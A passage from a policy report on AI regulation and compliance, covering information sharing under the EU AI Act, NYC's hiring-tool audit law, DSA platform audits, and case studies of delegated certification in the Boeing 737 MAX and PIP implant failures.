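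Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, identifies a similar gap in investigations. The Act places no specific duty on other companies in the chain to help the provider investigate a serious incident. The provider must retain the logs it controls, but if it uses a model over the internet, it typically cannot access the logs recorded where the model runs. It is also unclear whether platforms that host other companies' models count as distributors, because the Act's definition covers those who supply AI systems and these platforms mostly supply models.

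CERRE's members are companies, regulators and universities. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input for the 2025 paper, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft for the 2026 one. CERRE says these members bear no responsibility for the contents. These ties matter more for the recommendations, some of which would limit suppliers' obligations, than for the gaps, which anyone can check against the text of the Act.

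### Getting information to the company that needs it

Schnurr recommends that the duty to sign an information-sharing agreement under Article 25 fall only on suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system in question. Each supplier would then collect the information it needs from its own suppliers. The Canadian firm would not have to find and sign agreements with companies further along the chain than it can see, and a website that an AI agent happens to consult would have no duty to sign one. Requiring a contract with every supplier could be unworkable for small providers, who may struggle to get them all to agree.

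When companies rely on direct contracts, information can be lost at every handover. If a warning from the labelling company must pass through three handovers, and each works 80% of the time, it reaches the Canadian firm only 51% of the time. Schnurr concedes that the Act largely leaves undefined what companies further up the chain owe each other. Suppliers could also avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it.

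The Act lets the AI Office recommend voluntary standard contract terms, which would save small companies legal fees on drafting. These terms could require suppliers to announce important changes unprompted, as well as to answer questions, since a customer can't ask about a flaw it doesn't know about. But suppliers can decline to use them. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a large cloud provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on it completely, so the provider typically offers a take-it-or-leave-it contract. The fines introduced by the Digital Omnibus give suppliers a reason to sign something, but a small customer may still have to accept the supplier's view of how much information is necessary.

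Financial regulation can compensate for a firm's weak bargaining power. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority makes regulated firms secure certain promises from the companies to which they outsource work. The supplier must disclose developments that could materially affect its service, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. A supplier that refuses risks losing a whole industry's business, so suppliers have offered special terms for financial firms, including small banks that could hardly have negotiated them alone. The method is less promising in sectors that a supplier could abandon without losing much business, and Reed and colleagues expect resistance over AI agents because their unwanted actions are so hard to predict.

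Trade secrecy is harder to overcome by contract. A supplier may be unwilling to reveal its data sources or security weaknesses to a customer that is also a competitor. Schnurr suggests giving the most sensitive information to a regulator instead, or to a trusted third party that verifies it and keeps it confidential. This protects the secret but can leave the company that has to adapt its product without the information it needs. The regulator also needs enough experts to understand what it receives, and the AI Office's evaluation unit is small. Article 25 is a legal obstacle too, because it frames the duty as one owed to the provider. It would be better to send the regulator the technical details and give customers a plain warning about what the model cannot safely do. Trade secrecy seldom justifies hiding that an incident happened.

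The UK has gone further and can supervise suppliers directly. The government may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the supplier must then submit annual self-assessments and take part in tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object, that rules from many countries could overlap or conflict, and that regulators may lack the expertise to combine what suppliers and users tell them. Microsoft, which has an interest in how far such rules reach, funded their research. The regime addresses disruption to the financial system, so it may do little about a model that runs reliably but treats applicants unfairly.

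A shared incident database could pass information between companies that have no contract with each other. Both CERRE papers propose that industry build one like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with standard report forms. The Canadian firm could then learn of the bank's problem without knowing that the bank's system used the same model. But companies have reasons not to contribute. Reed and colleagues observe that careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the company, which gives companies a reason to prefer not to know about problems. A voluntary report carries the same risk. Publishing details of an unrepaired weakness could also help attackers, and sharing information between competitors can raise problems under competition law.

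Making reports compulsory and restricting access to the technical details would deal with much of this. Each entry would also have to name the model and its version, but the reporting company may not know the version if its platform updates models without notice. Lawmakers could require platforms to tell customers which version they are using, which would reveal very little about how the model works.

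## How far AI audit and disclosure rules have been obeyed

Most of the AI laws described so far are too recent for anyone to measure compliance. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, has applied since July 2023. Outsiders have examined the employers, the bias auditors and the city agency that enforces the law, so there is evidence on almost every link in its chain of accountability.

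### New York City's law on hiring tools

An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these rules. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. In the earlier example, the law would bind the supermarket but not the Canadian firm that built the tool, because a city has little power over developers based elsewhere.

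The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing the rate at which the tool selects members of that group by the highest rate for any group. If the tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied and may keep using the tool, although someone could sue the employer under other discrimination laws. Lawmakers expected publicity to make applicants avoid biased employers and employers demand fairer tools.

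### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) measured how many employers had published the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

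| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for a report, often without success. An applicant with no training in what to look for would seldom find either.

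These percentages are not compliance rates, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 50% of the weight and an interview 30% is therefore covered, but one that uses the same software with those weights swapped is not, unless it lets the score overrule other conclusions. Nobody outside the company can see these weights, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision about coverage.

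Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a document might be missing. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided the law does not cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and chosen not to publish it, have posted the report somewhere obscure, or have sent its notices by email or post. Some of these are breaches and others are legal. The paper calls this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that have complied but cannot tell how many of the rest have broken the law, "null compliance".

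The true compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If 10% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, about 27 owed a report, and the 14 published reports mean roughly half complied. If 50% used one, about 134 owed a report and about one in ten complied. Both estimates assume that every employer that published a report was required to. Some may have published out of caution, and one posted its audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not apply to its tool.

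The employers' replies suggest that the law's scope matters a great deal. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One of the others used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. That is a more drastic change in conduct than publishing a report, but it leaves nothing to find on a website, so this employer is counted the same way as one that ignores the law.

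The sample is also limited mostly to employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and the students searched only about four months after the law took effect. More employers may have published since, but a later count would also be hard to interpret unless someone first established which employers use a covered tool.

### What the bias auditors saw

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, since some shared one with the company that supplied their tool. The published results look surprisingly good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But the reports left out about a fifth of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups, because DCWP's rules let auditors omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

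Auditors gave a different picture. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. According to Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, some interviewees said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't answer the researchers' questions, and may simply have stopped using the tool.

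Employers have a motive to withhold a bad result. Under Local Law 144, a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, and only if DCWP pursues it, whereas publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Many auditors in Gujarat reported false readings, but New York's published figures could be misleading overall even if each one is accurate, because employers with the worst figures are the most likely to keep them private. The data cannot prove that this happened, since employers with fair tools may also have been quicker to arrange an audit.

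The audits can also be inaccurate. Auditors need data that the tool's supplier often holds, but the law places no duty on suppliers, and confidentiality agreements sometimes blocked access. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance included so little about sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows of data "that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed an even split between men and women. Some auditors guessed applicants' race from their names, which the rules forbid.

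Auditors also disagreed about what independence requires. The law bars them from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool. Some employers still had another department of their own company do the audit, arguing that it was independent enough. Many auditors worked for companies they already had a relationship with, and some sold advice alongside the audit. One defended this by saying that working closely with clients on their data made the audit better. That may well be true, but the relationship also gives the auditor more business to lose.

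The interviews are not a representative survey. The researchers found some participants through their own networks, and some of the researchers had submitted comments to DCWP when it was writing the rules. The auditors reported some benefits. One said the audit had given clients their first written account of their AI system and had got their staff talking about how to use AI responsibly. Auditors have a commercial reason to say so, but a disclosure rule could plausibly change conduct inside a company this way.

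### The city agency and the state comptroller

Employers post the audit reports on their own websites and do not send them to DCWP. There is no central register, and the agency has mostly waited for complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert on AI or discrimination, that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources, and that it had not received a significant number of complaints.

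The law would probably draw few complaints even if many employers broke it, because an applicant must first suspect that a tool ranked the application, and then guess that the employer gave the tool enough weight for the law to apply. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller tested whether complaints reach DCWP by calling the city's 311 line about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never got there. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt), from a consultancy that advises employers on the law, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. If real complaints fared no better, DCWP would have received only about a quarter of those made by phone.

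The comptroller also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. If all 17 are real and include the one DCWP found, the agency detected about 6% of them. The true share may be higher, because an investigation could find that some of the 17 were not violations.

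DCWP had a formal enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither in making these decisions, so its detection rate was low even though better methods were available. All 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published an audit. The review therefore found faults among employers that had made a visible effort, and provided no evidence about those that had published nothing.

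DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, stronger reviews of bias audits, more help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would use interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate.

The proposals DCWP rejected were arguably more important than those it accepted. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified, though it might look into some. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But an agency that relies on complaints, and whose complaint line often fails, is unlikely to see such evidence. The changes it accepted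 should help it handle the cases that reach it, but they will do much less to reveal an employer that uses a covered tool and publishes nothing.

Wright and colleagues say that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but according to the comptroller's audit, proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. Even without special powers, DCWP could do a good deal, such as comparing employers' websites with suppliers' published lists of customers.

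A lack of resources has since become a weaker excuse. In May, the new commissioner told the council that DCWP had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, the most in its history (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed settlements and legal actions over delivery workers' pay, work schedules, junk fees and other matters, but none under Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If employers follow that advice, the prospect of enforcement will have led them to do something that the law alone had not reliably achieved in two years.

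### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), outsiders can tell which services must be audited, and so calculate what share of them publish a report, because the European Commission publicly names each one. The duty covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first reports were due in late 2024 from the 19 services that the Commission had designated first, and all 19 published one.

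Article 37 of the DSA requires each service to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timeframe for carrying them out (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The company then has one month to adopt a report that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify why and describe any other steps it has taken.

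*From regulation to reality*, an article in the audit firm KPMG's magazine *Compact*, counts negative overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services. But some of these opinions were "qualified", which means that the auditor found compliance except on particular points. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* puts the number of obligations at 178, so a service could meet nearly all of them and still be among the 18.

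The audit results were much milder on the most important duties, those in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found mostly positive opinions on these articles, with or without comments. Only X received a negative opinion, and the auditors declined to give one for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

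Some auditors gave no conclusions on certain provisions because the Commission was already investigating the services and might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that Facebook's auditor, EY, skipped 14 provisions on these grounds and TikTok's auditor, KPMG, skipped six. Holznagel sees no basis for this in Article 37. An auditor could report what it found and add that the Commission may know more, and X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give conclusions despite an open investigation. Skipping these provisions leaves the audit without conclusions on the duties that a regulator thinks a company may have broken.

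Even where auditors gave an opinion, they often measured the company against its own standard. The DSA requires platforms to act "promptly" and to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, but does not define these words. EY agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, that interpreting the law was Meta's job. Facebook decided that seven infringements in a year counted as frequent and that the penalty would start with a 24-hour block. EY then checked Facebook's conduct against such definitions. The DSA does not clearly allow this, since an auditor who has to assess compliance with the law must at some point decide what the law means. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets large developers write the safety framework they must follow.

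Auditors were most cautious about algorithms. EY said in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. EY did compare the documentation and code of YouTube's recommendation system with the company's public description of it. This comparison can show whether the description is accurate, but not whether the system promotes harmful videos.

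### What platforms did with the findings

Many of the auditors' recommendations were for more paperwork. The DSA requires a platform to assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. Auditors told AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search to write clearer policies on when such an assessment is necessary, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one. A platform could follow this advice in full and earn a better opinion the following year without changing the features it launches.

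TikTok, by contrast, stopped offering EU users a programme that rewarded them for watching videos, after the Commission challenged its failure to assess the risks before launch. Users could see this change, which resulted from the regulator's action rather than from an audit.

X is the clearest example of what happens after a critical audit report. Its auditor, FTI, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, whose report, within a year of FTI's, gave no opinion on those duties. BDO belongs to the industry group that had advised auditors not to give opinions on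 matters under investigation.

It is doubtful that BDO was entitled to withhold its opinions. X's choices are easier to defend, because Article 37 lets a company choose a new auditor each year and refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons. The duty to reply puts the refusal on record, as similar duties do for US government agencies. But the platform chooses who writes the next report, a power that agencies audited by the Government Accountability Office do not have.

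Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round. This may mean that companies rarely shop for a lenient auditor, or equally that few had a reason to, since EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits and were similarly cautious.

The second round of audits covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) finds that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions. Year-to-year changes in the number of negative opinions are hard to interpret because more services are now audited and auditors may have become stricter or more lenient. Comparing each first-round recommendation with what the same platform did a year later would be more informative, provided the auditor tested the platform and did not just read its new policy.

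The European Commission's first large penalty did not depend on these audits, although the Commission describes them in its audit rules as an important tool of supervision. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, in a case it had opened in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out. The investigation into X's handling of systemic risks was still open then. Albert notes that the Commission had also not said whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation. A clear answer would take little effort and would settle whether next year's reports cover the duties that matter most.

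### Frontier developers and voluntary pledges

Compliance with the safety framework requirement in California's SB 53 should be easy to count, because few developers are large enough to be covered and anyone can check whether each has a framework on its website. Compliance is harder to count among smaller developers, which must still publish basic facts about a frontier model. As in other cases of null compliance, an outsider cannot tell whether the law applies to a small company that publishes nothing and does not disclose how much computing power it used.

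Even a full set of published frameworks would not show that developers follow them. Checking that would mean comparing the tests and safeguards a company promised with those it used for a particular model, and SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to do this. A company could also drop a commitment from its framework, as the law allows, and still count as compliant.

Incident reports will be harder still to interpret, since the public will see only California's anonymous yearly summary. A low total could mean that few incidents occurred, that few met the law's narrow definition, or that developers did not report them. The state could estimate what share of publicly known incidents developers had reported by checking the reports against incidents revealed in other ways, such as by a victim or a journalist. That estimate would leave out incidents that nobody outside the company noticed.

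Compliance with the White House Accord cannot be measured until the first deadlines pass on 31 December 2026. The number of companies is known, so a compliance rate will be easy to calculate in January 2027. But if all six comply, that would show only that they had set up safety teams and signed contracts with auditors. Evidence of changed conduct would include a company delaying a release because of an audit, or repairing a safeguard and then having it retested.

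### Public agencies that report their own AI use

Governments also ask their own departments to disclose the AI they use. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools under a separate law, Local Law 35. Agencies report their own tools, and people have long doubted that the list is complete. citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez opens hearing on AI and automated decision systems* (2024) summarises a hearing at which Gutiérrez raised concerns about incomplete reports and introduced four bills on AI governance and transparency.

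An April 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller found that state agencies were largely left to regulate their own use of AI, without strong central oversight (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*). In 2026 the comptroller followed up on New York City's AI governance and again addressed the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its March 2026 list contained a record number of tools.

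A record number of entries is hard to interpret as a measure of compliance. Agencies may have become more honest, or they may have bought more software, in which case the share they leave out could also have grown. As with the hiring law, the total that should have been reported is unknown. Agencies also have little to gain from a complete list, since each entry invites questions and an omission is unlikely to be discovered.

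The city pays for most of its software, so an auditor could check its list against contracts and invoices, a second source that private employers lack. The auditor could then ask each agency about any AI product missing from the list. Receipts were useful to Chile's tax authority for the same reason. This check would miss free chatbots that staff use on their own initiative and AI features that a supplier adds to a program the agency already has. To find those, the auditor would need to visit some agencies and look at what is running on their computers.

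## Case reports on delegated certification in aviation and medical devices

Unlike compliance counts, official inquiries and court cases can sometimes show how people inside a company or an agency let an obligation lapse, because investigators and judges can demand emails, test results and testimony. Two well-documented failures involve certifiers acting for the public. In one, Boeing employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In the other, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP, a French maker of breast implants.

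### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

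The FAA delegates some of the checks on a new aircraft to its manufacturer. Under a programme created in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who judge compliance on the FAA's behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, the FAA was supposed to delegate the review of low-risk, well-understood designs and stay directly involved with new or safety-critical ones.

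The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. By March 2017 it had delegated all 91, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Insurance Journal (2020) adds that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while Boeing's unit had 1,500.

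The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions, concluded that the extent of delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. It relied on Boeing to identify which changes from earlier models were significant, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one.

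### What did not reach the FAA

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees who represented the FAA agreed with the plan.

Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. By comparison, when Boeing settled 13 unrelated FAA enforcement cases in 2015, it paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms.

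Boeing also changed MCAS during certification. It had designed the system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the aircraft's tail surface further. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

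| Information | Who knew | Who did not know | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" (2012) | At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing | The FAA, as far as the committee could find | The FAA, by questioning the assumption that pilots respond within 4 seconds |
| A single faulty sensor might trigger MCAS (2015–16) | Representatives who raised it, and their colleagues | The FAA, which the representative who raised it in 2016 did not tell | Boeing, by redesigning MCAS |
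| MCAS had become more powerful (2016) | Boeing managers and the FAA's test pilots | The FAA official responsible for the manual and the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment | The FAA, by keeping the review of MCAS |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet (2017) | Boeing, including one representative | The FAA and airlines, until after the first crash | Boeing, by repairing it before its planned date of 2020 |

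The third row shows a failure inside the FAA as well as at Boeing. The test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS, but the engineer who recommended letting Boeing approve the system did not.

Boeing broke no rule by withholding much of this information. It treated its revised hazard assessment as an internal document and did not submit it. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a later report by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The reporting duty was too narrow, since it let Boeing withhold the test result that most clearly contradicted its assumptions about pilots.

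The representatives worked for Boeing but were supposed to serve the FAA. They raised some concerns within the company, but colleagues dismissed those concerns. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A year later, the FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of that estimate. FAA engineers had also drafted a critical review of how Boeing had presented MCAS. Managers were still considering the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it because they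 "considered it overtaken by events".

HSToday reports that the Inspector General found the FAA's response broadly followed its procedures for assessing risk after an accident. If so, those procedures allowed a known danger to continue for months.

In the criminal case, prosecutors assigned blame more narrowly. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

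### What Congress changed

In December 2020, the US Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which kept delegated certification but changed its terms. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and limits what the FAA may delegate. It also removed a provision that required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's procedures manual, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile.

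Since January 2022 the FAA has also had to approve each new representative, though the manufacturer still selects them, according to the US Code section on govinfo. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* reports that FAA safety advisers communicate with the representatives throughout certification, and that supervisors who pressure representatives face civil penalties. These measures give representatives a contact at the FAA and some protection for using it, which would have helped the engineer who raised concerns in 2016.

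Later reviews suggest that the new terms have not solved the problem. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted them all, but the Inspector General's office lists two as still open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on certifying new versions of old models, the rule that let Boeing treat the MAX as a variation on a 1967 design. In 2024 an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, but that opportunities for retaliation remained.

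A Senate Commerce Committee investigation that relied on whistleblowers concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests for the return to service. The tests measured how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure. The assumption made about this before the crashes had proved wrong.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The failure at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) involved fraud. PIP sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark, and its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, assessed its quality system and the implants' design file. The file named an approved medical-grade gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

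TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the facts in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Before the visits, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the related paperwork, so the auditors saw a factory that matched its documents.

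Purchase records could have exposed the fraud. If three-quarters of the implants contained industrial gel, PIP was buying only about a quarter of the approved gel that its sales required. An auditor could have compared the two amounts without testing the gel, much as Chile's tax inspectors compare one firm's receipts with another's.

Employees knew about the gel, and surgeons saw an unusual number of ruptured implants. The US Food and Drug Administration had also publicly criticised the factory in 2000, but for its manufacturing of saline implants, not for the gel. TÜV continued to certify PIP until March 2010, when French inspectors found the industrial silicone and the authorities took the implants off the market. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

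PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV. In the *Schmitt* case, the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because there was no sign that TÜV had received such evidence.

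This rule gives certifiers a reason to look less closely, because those that find fewer warning signs will come under the stricter duty less often. But if certifiers had to pay for every fraud they missed, they would in effect be insuring against their clients' dishonesty, and few firms would take the work.

French courts disagreed about TÜV's conduct. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it, and a criminal court did convict PIP's founder of fraud. But fraud can deceive careful and careless auditors alike, so the conviction did not settle whether TÜV had been negligent. Victims waited more than a decade after the fraud was discovered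 for a court to settle that question.

### The reform of notified bodies

The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies, the organizations that certify medical devices, in 2013 and replaced its medical device rules in 2017. Experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess organizations applying to become notified bodies, which national authorities used to do alone. This makes it harder for a certifier to benefit from one lenient country.

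The 2017 regulation also requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must, where appropriate, check that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished products, which could have exposed PIP. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

Stricter entry requirements reduced the number of notified bodies. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified, far fewer than had worked under the old rules. Manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of existing devices, and many applied late. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, partly to prevent device shortages in hospitals. Some older devices therefore stayed on the market for years without passing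 the stricter assessment. There is a similar risk of too few notified bodies under the AI Act, because those that assess AI in medical devices will need expertise in both fields.

### Safety reports that pilots are willing to file

Aviation also has a reporting arrangement that works fairly well. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

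The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has received the reports since 1976. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out alerts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it another way. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

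Many airlines run a second kind of programme that adds follow-up. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union reviews each report and tries to agree on a correction, such as retraining or a clearer procedure. The FAA gives up some chances to punish and in return learns of errors it would probably never have detected.

A similar reporting programme would not have stopped PIP's management, because these programmes do not protect deliberate fraud. It might have helped Boeing's representatives, but only if it had also protected their jobs. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away, but engineers fear being punished by their employer. The volume of reports does not prove that the programmes prevent accidents, and aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

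### From these cases to AI

The MAX and PIP cases show how delegated certification can fail, but not how often it does. In the MAX case, a safety concern reached the regulator's own representative and went no further. In the PIP case, the certifier visited the factory eight times without discovering what the factory put in its products. US manufacturers also used delegation for aircraft that never crashed, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, on more than ten million flights a year. Investigators also benefit from hindsight. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records and knew which system to look for, while a reviewer in 2016 would have seen the warnings about MCAS among many other engineering concerns.

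An aircraft manufacturer needs permission to change an approved design, but an AI developer may update a model every few weeks. The kind of late change that caught the FAA unawares would be routine in AI. Requiring developers to tell reviewers about changes, including those the developers consider minor, is therefore even more important for AI than for aircraft.

Any competent laboratory can check an implant's gel against the approved recipe, but an AI model has no approved recipe to check against. The PIP remedies of surprise visits and matching records, like back-checks, therefore work better for checking claims about what a developer did, such as how much computing power it used, than for judging safety.

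Failures are also easier to see in aviation than in AI. A crash is public, flight recorders preserve the final minutes, and a permanent agency investigates. A biased hiring tool leaves no physical evidence, and its logs may belong to several companies. Regulators can ground every aircraft of one type within days, as they did in March 2019, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded copies of it.

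## Case reports from AI incidents in 2026

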